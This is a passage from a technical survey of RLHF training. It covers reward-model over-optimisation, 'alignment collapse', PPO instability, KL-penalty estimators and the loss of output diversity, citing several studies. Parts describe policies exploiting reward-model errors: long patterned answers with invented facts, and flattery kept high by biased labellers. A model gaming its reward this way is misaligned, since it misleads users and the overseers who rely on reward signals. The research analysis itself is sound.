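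$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \bigl\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal{I}(x,y)\bigr\rangle$$

The vector $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when response $y$ gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the change in those parameters that would most increase the policy's average reward. Their inner product therefore estimates how much the response will raise or lower future rewards once people have labelled it.

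This exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. If the reward model learns from direct ratings of true quality $U$, a simpler version is

$$r_\phi \;-\; \gamma\,(r_\phi - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how easily training changes this response's score. Take $\gamma = 1$ and a squared gradient of 0.5. An overrated response with a score of 3 and a true quality of 1 ends up with 2. An underrated one with a score of 2 and a true quality of 2.5 ends up with 2.25, and now ranks higher. Gauthier and colleagues call training with such a correction foresighted policy optimisation (FPO).

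In practice, $U$ is unknown, so the practical version of the method uses the change in a response's score from when the reward model was last trained on new data. If the score fell, the response was probably overrated, and the method lowers its reward.

The correction depends on accurate labels. The exact term favours whatever will raise future scores, so it discourages overrated responses only because accurate labels will lower their scores when the reward model is retrained. If labellers share a bias, such as a preference for flattery, retraining would keep the scores of flattering responses high, and the term would not discourage the policy from producing them.

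Gauthier and colleagues argue that without the steering term, training can end in what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and feedback on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. The example about length shows how honest feedback can keep such a cycle going, because each reward model is right about the latest answers but wrong about the ones the policy will write next. When the policy writes 500- and 600-word answers, retraining on the latest comparisons gives a slope of −5. PPO then shortens the answers past the ideal 300 words, because a straight line has no peak. Once the answers are 100 and 200 words long, retraining restores the slope of 3 and the cycle repeats.

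A reward model that could represent a curve would avoid this cycle if its data covered enough lengths. Keeping the old comparisons would also help. An equal mix of old and new comparisons gives a slope of about −0.08, so length would hardly affect the reward.

Their simulations show the same dependence. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where true quality had a single peak. With a small reward model trained on the latest 50 samples, standard training first moved the policy towards the peak, but the policy then drifted away. Enlarging the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem. Training the reward model on the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably help, but training it on the whole history brought the policy close to the peak.

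### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt. The method picked one by its reward, with or without the correction, and trained the policy to make that response more likely. They then trained only the final layer of the reward model, using a comparison between the chosen response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model. The same frozen copy replaced human judges, preferring responses to which it gave a high probability.

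Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The win rates exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without that access, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
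| FPO with access, against FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A developer could use only the version without access, and its advantage is small. The one-sided $p$-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. All the training runs used the same random seed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about 49% for all three policies, so the correction did not noticeably reduce general ability.

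The larger advantage is also hard to interpret. The simulated judge was a copy of the starting model and preferred text to which that model assigned high probability. A correction based on its preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much like a KL penalty, which may explain part of the advantage. The comparisons are between trained policies, so they can't show whether standard training had made the model worse. The experiment also did not use PPO. It supports the idea that the correction can help, but the evidence for collapse comes from the simulations.

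### Which conditions decide the outcome

The disagreement between the two studies of iterated training is smaller than it first appears, because they tested different conditions.

| Experiment | Reward model's data | Where the policy starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | all rounds | supervised model | best results, with some over-optimisation left |
| Wolf and colleagues | latest round | supervised model | better than one round, worse than using all data |
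| Wolf and colleagues | equal-sized sample from all rounds | previous policy | no recovery after the second round |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small reward model | latest 50 samples | previous policy | drifts away from the best point |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small reward model | full history | previous policy | close to the best point |
| Gauthier and colleagues, larger reward model | latest 50 samples | previous policy | little or no collapse |

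The results of both studies support keeping all the old comparisons. This costs little compared with collecting new ones, although training the reward model takes longer as the data accumulate. Larger reward models also helped in both studies. Restarting from the supervised model protects against damage from earlier rounds but discards whatever the policy had learned. The warning about collapse applies mainly to systems that continue from the latest policy with a limited reward model and mostly recent data. A developer who already avoids those conditions has less to gain from a steering correction, and nobody has tested such a correction on a large system.

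### Errors that feedback can no longer reach

Retraining can correct an error only if people see the responses that would reveal it. Casper and colleagues' 2023 review, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how iterated training can remove those responses. Overrated features become more common in the policy's output, and therefore in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied responses, the accumulated errors are hard to correct with further feedback.

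The number of useful comparisons falls quickly as one kind of response becomes rare. Suppose that the reward model underrates short answers, and that labellers compare two independent responses from the policy. Only a pair with one short and one long answer directly shows which length people prefer. If 20% of the policy's answers are short, 1,000 comparisons contain about 320 such pairs. At 1% there are about 20, and at 0.1% only 2. With so few pairs, the reward model would learn almost nothing about its mistake even if labellers judged every pair correctly.

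This account fits the failed runs of Wolf and colleagues, who attribute the lack of recovery partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policy spread its probability less widely over different responses. Such a narrow policy also gives PPO few alternatives to reinforce, even if the new reward model would score them highly.

A loss of diversity can cause over-optimisation as well as result from it, because new comparisons may lack the kinds of answers that the policy has abandoned. Keeping old comparisons in the training data preserves some of these answers. Another safeguard is to take one response in each pair from a fixed earlier model, as Gauthier and colleagues did in the Llama experiment. Labellers then still see such answers, but only if the earlier model wrote them reasonably often.

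## Why PPO training runs become unstable

Unlike over-optimisation, instability is usually visible on the training charts. The KL divergence may jump within a few updates, or responses may lengthen until they reach the length limit. The critic's error may spike. The policy's entropy may fall almost to zero, so that every sample for a prompt looks the same. Results can also vary with the random seed. In the iterated training of Wolf and colleagues, some runs recovered from over-optimisation and others did not.

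### A smooth run can still fail

Stable training curves don't rule out over-optimisation. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO on Chinese prompts. The training loss settled and the reward rose, but higher rewards did not mean better responses as judged by humans or GPT-4.

Other measurements did change sharply when reward stopped tracking judged quality. The KL divergence and the average response length rose, while perplexity fell. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a policy with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it chose among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The policy had settled into long answers with a fixed pattern and gave their tokens high probability, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. The distribution of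 reward scores on held-out prompts kept its shape while training was going well, then developed a long tail of very high scores.

The extra length probably came from the reward model. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human judgments, it had scored the longer response higher, and that response often contained invented facts. Length is only a warning sign, because a longer answer is better on some prompts.

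### One score for hundreds of tokens

PPO has to estimate how much each of several hundred tokens contributed to a single score. At $\lambda = 1$, and leaving out the KL deductions, a token's advantage is $r_\phi(x,y) - V(s_t)$. The score is the same for every token, so advantages within a response differ only through the critic's values. If the critic predicts values near zero throughout and the response scores 2, every token gets an advantage of about 2, including those in the response's worst sentence.

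Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that one structural cause of instability is that each response shifts the probabilities of nearly all its tokens in the same direction, with longer responses having a larger effect. If the gradients of different tokens are independent and similar in size, the size of their sum grows with the square root of the response's length, so a 400-token response produces a gradient twice as large as a 100-token one unless the software divides by length.

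The advantages of early tokens are noisier because a good critic predicts the score much less accurately from the first ten tokens of a 200-token response than from the first 190. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their formula doesn't support it, because the score contributes the same variance at every position when there is no discounting.

The shared signal adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it on average. A token that makes no difference to quality appears in good and bad responses alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel over enough samples. A batch holds only a few hundred responses, so they cancel only partly within a single update.

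Chen and colleagues give PPO a finer signal by deleting single words from each sentence, recording how the reward model's score changes, and using the changes to divide the score among sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed bounds. When they trained Gemma-2-9B with this version of PPO, its responses won about 53% of comparisons against those from ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The policy also moved further from the reference model than under ordinary PPO, without collapsing.

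Dividing the score more finely does not always make training more stable. When Chen and colleagues used more aggressive learning rates and KL settings, dividing the score over tokens alone led to early instability more readily than dividing it over sentences. People judge claims and sentences, and a reward model trained on whole responses has little reliable information about single tokens. The experiment is good evidence that better credit assignment helps, but weaker evidence that a single score for the whole response causes collapse, because ordinary PPO did not collapse in the main comparison either.

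### A critic with a moving target

The critic is supposed to tell the tokens apart, but its target changes with every update. For a partial response it has to predict

$$V(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_{k\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}\Bigr]$$

A policy update changes both the likely continuation and the log ratios in the sum. If $\beta$ is 0.02, 300 tokens remain, and the average log ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per token, the expected penalty rises from 0.3 to 0.9 points. A critic that was exactly right before the update now overestimates the return by 0.6 points, even if the reward model's score is unchanged.

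The harm from the critic's errors depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, they make the update noisier but do not bias it, because each prediction depends only on the earlier tokens. At lower values, they do bias it. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9, which gives the temporal-difference error at the last token a weight of 0.12 in the advantage estimate for a token 20 places earlier, and 0.005 for one 50 places earlier. For tokens further back, the score affects the estimate almost entirely through the critic's intermediate predictions. In their comparison, $\lambda = 0$ gave less variable estimates than $\lambda = 1$ but made training numerically less stable.

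Copying the critic from the reward model, as InstructGPT did, is natural but imperfect, because the reward model learned to score finished responses and the critic has to evaluate partial ones. Zheng and colleagues compared such a critic with one copied from the supervised model and given a randomly initialised output layer. The two runs differed early on but converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before updating the policy improved stability more than the choice of initialisation did. Without this step, the policy's first updates rely on a critic that is still mostly wrong. They recommend it in place of the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from zero.

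### Samples from an older policy

PPO's objective assumes that the current policy is close to the one that generated the batch, and each further gradient step on the same batch makes this assumption less accurate. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the changed probability of the current token, but not for the changed probability of the tokens before it. The advantages are also still estimates for the old policy. Clipping limits the damage, but once a token's ratio has passed the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours, the token's clipped term has zero gradient and does not push the ratio back.

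*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* replaces the clipped objective with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}\,(\rho_t-1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the slope of this objective is 1 at a ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and −1 at 1.4. Beyond 1.2, where the clipped objective is flat, the negative slope pushes the token's ratio back towards 1.2.

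The researchers trained 80 Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. The baseline was GRPO, which has no critic, and the main runs had no KL penalty. With clipping, training became unstable at about eight passes over each batch and collapsed in most configurations at 16. The quadratic penalty extended the stable range, but at 16 passes training still broke down for the smallest and largest models, although the 3-billion-parameter model trained normally.

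Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight minibatches did not by itself cause collapse, but combining it with four passes over the batch could. InstructGPT used a milder setting, with a single pass over eight minibatches. Zheng and colleagues found training less sensitive to old samples. When they fixed the old policy in PPO's ratio at the reference model, which they liken to using an infinitely large sample buffer, they saw only fluctuations late in training.

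Large training systems often generate text and update the policy at the same time to avoid leaving hardware idle, so each sample comes from a policy that is a few updates old by the time it is used for training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models this way at lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Runs without a KL penalty were unstable, and a small penalty ($\beta = 0.005$) stabilised them.

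The quadratic penalty also had an effect with a learned reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with leave-one-out advantages (RLOO), which compare each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. They changed only the clipped objective.

| Measure | Supervised model | With clipping | With quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
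| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| The same average, trained without a KL penalty | – | 50.5 | 57.2 |

Responses grew longer as the reward rose with clipping, but stayed roughly the same length with the quadratic penalty. Most of clipping's gain on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, disappeared after adjusting for length. The update rule can therefore affect how far a policy exploits the reward model as well as whether the run breaks down. The researchers did not compare the two policies at equal reward or equal KL divergence, so part of the quadratic penalty's benefit may come from slower optimisation.

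### Near-ties in the reward

Small differences in reward can have large effects on the best policy, even if the optimiser works perfectly. In Xu's analysis, the highest achievable total reward changes smoothly with the reward function, but the action that achieves it can switch suddenly. For example, if one response scores 2.00 and another 1.99, the unpenalised optimal policy always gives the first. If the first score drops by 0.02, the optimal policy switches to always giving the second.

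Xu proves that adding an entropy bonus makes the map from reward to optimal policy continuous again, but also makes the policy more random. The KL penalty has a similar effect. In the closed-form optimum, a response's probability $p$ changes with its own reward at the rate $p(1-p)/\beta$, which is at most $1/(4\beta)$. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses above equal probability and generates nothing else.

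| $\beta$ | Probability of the first response before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.02 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Such ties are common in language, both because many answers are equally acceptable and because the reward may leave something out. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation and a fabricated one earn the same reward, and a tiny bonus for brevity or format may break the tie. Xu points out that developers can do this deliberately by adding a small reward for the behaviour they want.

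The argument applies to optimal policies, though, and PPO reaches its policy in small steps. In a run with a frozen reward model, the reward function doesn't change. The cliff therefore better explains different results from two nearly identical reward models, or a shift in behaviour after a developer retrains one, than a sudden jump mid-run.

### How the KL term can cause instability

The KL penalty can steady training, but some ways of computing it do the reverse. Software has to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and developers use several formulas. Write $q$ for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. The common estimators are

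$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

The first is the log ratio used in InstructGPT. The estimates below are for the earlier two-token example, where the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
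| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average and $k_2$ is slightly off. GRPO uses $k_3$, whose values are never negative and vary less here. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that gives a good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad gradient.

Changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes the penalty on a given piece of text, and it changes how often the policy writes that text:

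$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

If a developer adds $k$ to the loss, the software computes only the first part of the gradient, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling. If the developer subtracts $k$ from the reward, PPO treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only the second part. For $k_1$, the first part averages zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss gives only noise.

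The next table shows the average pull on the first token's logit, the raw score from which the network computes the token's probability. The reference probability is 25% throughout, so a correct penalty lowers the logit when the policy gives the token a probability above 25% and raises it when the probability is below 25%.

| Estimator and place | Policy's probability 50% | Policy's probability 5% |
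|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward (correct) | −0.275 | +0.088 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.275 | +0.088 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.250 | +0.200 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.025 | −0.112 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, prove that the first two rows agree on fresh samples if one treats the whole response as a single action. When applied token by token, $k_2$ in the loss omits each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. With $k_3$ in the loss, the pull has the right direction but is too weak on tokens the policy overuses and too strong on tokens it has almost stopped using.

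The last row has the wrong sign in the second column, and this creates a feedback loop. If the reference gives a token probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.01, $k_1$ is −3.0, a bonus for using the token more. But $k_3$ is 16, a large deduction, so PPO makes the token rarer. When its probability falls to 0.001, $k_3$ is 194. The policy seldom samples such a token, so the average penalty may look modest until it does.

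The harmful part of $k_3$ is closely related to forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which reverses the order of the two distributions in the usual penalty. Placing $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy to reduce the usual divergence but, at each token, to increase the forward one. A forward-KL penalty placed directly in the reward would be more extreme. Forward KL is an average over the reference model's text, but the samples come from the policy, so each sample must be weighted by $q$, which makes the penalty $q\log q$. For the token with probabilities 0.2 and 0.001, that is about 1,060.

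*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) lists the derivatives of the two penalties with respect to $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which are $\log u + 1$ for the usual KL and $-1/u$ for forward KL. For a token with $u = 0.005$, these are about −4.3 and −200. The steep forward KL derivative is useful when the penalty is a term in the loss, because it pushes the token's probability back up. If the penalty is part of the reward instead, PPO only receives a large penalty for having sampled the token.

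### Experiments on the KL estimators

Shah and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with checked answers, fresh samples and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at several values, which is consistent with the term adding noise without restraining the policy.

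Training was stable both with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but the policies trained with $k_1$ were more accurate. At $\beta = 0.05$, their average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and forward KL during training to find out why, but neither explained the difference.

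The clearest evidence about the cause of the collapse comes from a run that put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. A Qwen model trained this way at $\beta = 0.1$ did better than one with $k_3$ in the loss alone. The collapse therefore came from the missing part of the estimator's gradient, not from its values.

Liu and colleagues ran smaller GRPO experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with $\beta = 0.5$. Putting $k_1$ in the loss had almost the same effect as using no penalty, so the noise it adds does not always destabilise a run. With $k_2$ in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference model, and reward and length varied less than with $k_3$.

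They also identify a common error in GRPO-style software. If the policy has changed since a batch was sampled, a KL term in the loss must be weighted by the ratio $\rho_t$, and most implementations omit this correction. PPO's objective applies it automatically when the KL term is in the reward.

Classic PPO puts the KL estimator $k_1$ in the reward, so a biased KL gradient can't explain its instability. This bias is mainly a problem in newer software that lets users choose the estimator and where to put it.

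### What PPO-max found to matter

Zheng and colleagues tried the usual stabilising tricks separately and combined the most useful ones in a version they call PPO-max.

| Change to ordinary PPO | Effect |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | much the same drift as before |
| Standardising rewards and clipping them at ±0.3 | steadier, but the warning signs kept rising |
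| Standardising and clipping advantages | similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
| Other clipping ranges for PPO's ratio | little effect |
| KL penalty on each token, $\beta = 0.05$ | stable over long runs |
| Entropy bonus | stable if tuned well, but a 10% change in its limit made runs fail |
| Training the critic before the policy | steadier start |
| Limiting the size of the gradient | no clear difference |

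Clipping rewards removes the incentive to chase extreme scores, but it also erases differences between the scores it clips. If standardised scores follow a normal distribution, clipping at ±0.3 gives about three quarters of them one of just two values. With looser limits, the policy changed more and earned higher rewards, but people did not judge its outputs to be better. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend loose clipping with a KL penalty. They also warn against using several kinds of clipping at once, because clipping both the advantages and the critic's loss worked badly.

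PPO-max standardises and clips rewards, adds the KL penalty, and initialises the critic from the reward model, then trains the critic alone. It also keeps the sample buffer small and mixes in pretraining text, as InstructGPT did. Training with PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapse. On English prompts about harmful requests, people preferred the PPO-max model's responses in 62% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 5%. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

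The ablations are less certain than these totals. Zheng and colleagues present them as training curves for one model size, without showing how much results varied between seeds, and say that they aimed for stability more than final quality. Their finding on the KL penalty also differs from that of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect. That coefficient is 50 times smaller than Zheng and colleagues' and may have been too weak to matter, although the two teams' reward models may also have had different scales.

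### How much to blame on each part

Runs that leave out parts of the training setup are the most useful for separating the causes of instability. In every row below, a program checked the answers and there was no critic, so neither a flawed reward model nor critic error can explain the outcome.

| Samples | KL term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| fresh | none | stable |
| fresh | $k_3$ in the reward | partial or complete collapse |
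| each batch reused 16 times | none | collapse in most configurations |
| 5 to 20 updates old | none | unstable |
| 5 to 20 updates old | $k_1$ in the reward | stable |

Samples from an older version of the policy can by themselves destabilise a run, and so can a KL term with the wrong gradient. A correctly computed KL penalty stabilised runs that were otherwise unstable. When the samples came from the current policy, however, stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and in a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues the best results came with no penalty.

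A learned reward adds a slower kind of failure. In ordinary PPO runs, Zheng and colleagues saw the policy drift towards long, repetitive answers while the loss stayed smooth, and rescaling the rewards did not stop it. The reward model determines which habits PPO reinforces, but its test accuracy is a poor guide to how PPO will behave. After 200 training steps, their reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when they started it from the earlier version.

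The evidence that the critic or the single final score causes instability is weaker. A better-prepared critic mainly improved the start of training, and finer credit assignment improved a PPO run that had not collapsed. GRPO and RLOO have no critic but also become unstable, so replacing PPO with either of them removes only one possible cause. Nobody has yet varied the reward model, the KL term, the critic and the age of the samples within one PPO system over many seeds, so how much each contributes to instability is unknown.

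## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

A PPO run can stay stable and improve a model's answers even as they become less varied. Someone who asks a question once may notice only the improvement. The loss matters more to a developer who samples many solutions in the hope that one works, or to users whose views differ from the majority's. PPO starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already changed, so a lack of variety in the final model may not be due to PPO.

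### Wording, meaning and other kinds of variety

Suppose a user asks for a way to relax, and two invented models each choose among four answers with equal probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Take a warm bath. | Take a warm bath. |
| Second answer | Run yourself a hot bath. | Take a long walk. |
| Third answer | Soak in the tub tonight. | Take a short nap. |
| Fourth answer | Fill the bathtub and relax. | Take a day off. |
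| Entropy of the whole answer | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Different words | 16 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| Different suggestions | 1 | 4 |

Model A has more varied wording, but it always suggests a bath. Entropy, $-\sum p\log p$, is the same for both models, because each chooses among four equally likely strings and the formula doesn't account for what the strings mean. Token entropy is the same quantity calculated at each position and averaged over the response.

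The usual measure of wording counts different n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the count $U$ by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Researchers average the result over $n$ from 1 to 5.

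For meaning, a separate network (Sentence-BERT, or SBERT) turns each response into a vector $e_i$, and similar meanings should give vectors that point in similar directions. The diversity of $K$ responses is one minus their average pairwise similarity:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It is 1 if all $K$ responses are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. Fifteen identical responses and one unrelated one would score about 1.3. Another measure uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) to predict whether one response implies or contradicts another.

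Researchers measure variety among correct answers by discarding the wrong ones and applying the same formulas to the rest. Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct, gives indirect evidence because it rises little with $k$ if every sample makes the same attempt. Measuring variety in viewpoints requires a person or another model to judge which position each response takes, because two texts can differ greatly in content and still take the same side.

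Even measures of meaning can miss sameness that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The developers of those methods had tested them on wording and vector similarity.

### PPO and SFT on the same summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of PPO with a learned reward in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran PPO from the SFT model with $\beta = 0.05$. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model with the same reward model. For instruction following, they used existing SFT and PPO models from the AlpacaFarm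 project.

A GPT-4 judge rated PPO's summaries of Reddit posts above the SFT model's. It did the same for news articles, which none of the models had trained on. Best-of-16 beat PPO on summaries, but PPO did best at following instructions.

To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the variety in a set with one summary of each post.

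| Measure | Per-input | Across-input |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | much lower after PPO | slightly lower after PPO |
| Meaning (SBERT) | much lower after PPO | slightly lower after PPO |
| Logic (NLI) | no meaningful difference | no meaningful difference |

A second family of models, OPT, showed the same differences in wording and meaning at several sizes. The across-input loss is small, but even summaries of unrelated posts became more alike. Best-of-16 kept across-input variety in wording and meaning at or above the SFT level, although it produced the better summaries. The reward model's preferences therefore don't fully explain the loss, and better summaries don't require it. However, best-of-16 moves at most about 1.8 nats from the SFT model, and PPO usually moves further, so the comparison can't separate the effect of PPO's updates from that of stronger optimisation.

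The result is also narrower than it is often taken to be, because Kirk and colleagues reported diversity only for summaries. They found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models, but they suspect that the measures work poorly on long answers, and PPO's answers tended to be longer. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) partly fills this gap, reporting that RLHF lowered diversity in most of its comparisons, which included the chat questions of MT-Bench. Kirk and colleagues also did not include the pretrained model, so their figures show how much diversity PPO removed after SFT but not how much SFT had already removed.

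They then varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ across 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that stronger penalties gave less diverse summaries, which were also generally worse. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, a larger $\beta$ should instead preserve more of the SFT model's variety, because it keeps the policy closer to that model.

Kirk and colleagues don't explain why raising $\beta$ reduced variety. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a larger $\beta$ should increase it, so the cause is probably in the training. One possibility is the critic, whose output layer was randomly initialised. A large KL penalty would have given the critic a large and shifting target to learn, and because it shared a network with the policy, its errors could have disturbed the policy directly. Whatever the cause, a developer can't count on restoring variety by raising $\beta$.

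### Early confusion about the stage

Kirk and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2021 and 2022, that found less varied output after RLHF in specific settings. In 2022 the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* also attributed striking confidence and repetition in text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 series, to RLHF. A later correction explained that OpenAI had trained this model with a different method, though the post still cites other cases that seem to come from RLHF.

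*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the company Conjecture, then repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The original results didn't reproduce, and in some cases RLHF models had higher entropy than base models, which have had only pretraining. Comparing released models can't settle the question, because they may differ in data and other training as well as in the method under study.

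In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) trained a controlled series of models and measured them after each training stage. They separated the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A claim such as "SFT causes most of the loss of diversity" can therefore be true of one kind of diversity and false of the other.

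More recently, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how much token entropy changed at each stage when a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained with SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO.

| Stage | Token entropy | Share of the base value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 nats | 100% |
| After SFT | 1.055 nats | 90% |
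| After DPO | 0.776 nats | 66% |

On this measure, DPO caused about 70% of the total fall. *The Alignment Tax* also reports that the diversity of whole responses fell more than token entropy did. This can happen because a model can still spread probability over several synonyms when its responses all have much the same meaning. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar narrowing during GRPO, with steady falls in the entropy of the first token and in variety of meaning and style. The entropy was lowest on prompts where the model earned high rewards, so the policy's confidence was uneven across prompts.

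### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed account of where variety is lost. They tested 13 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and, for reasoning models, compared only the final answers.

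The checkpoints belong to three lines of training from the same base model:

- **Think** learned from 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning by two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT. It then had its own SFT on examples from more sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards.

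The next table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The table is good evidence that SFT can remove most of a model's variety before reinforcement learning begins. It doesn't show how much variety PPO with a learned reward would have removed, because the reinforcement learning here used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

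The 93% is also partly due to how little RL-Zero changed the model, since a policy that behaves much like the base model will keep most of its variety. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on a single attempt and the RL-Zero versions between 50% and 61%, while Think reached 93%. On creative writing, a judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time.

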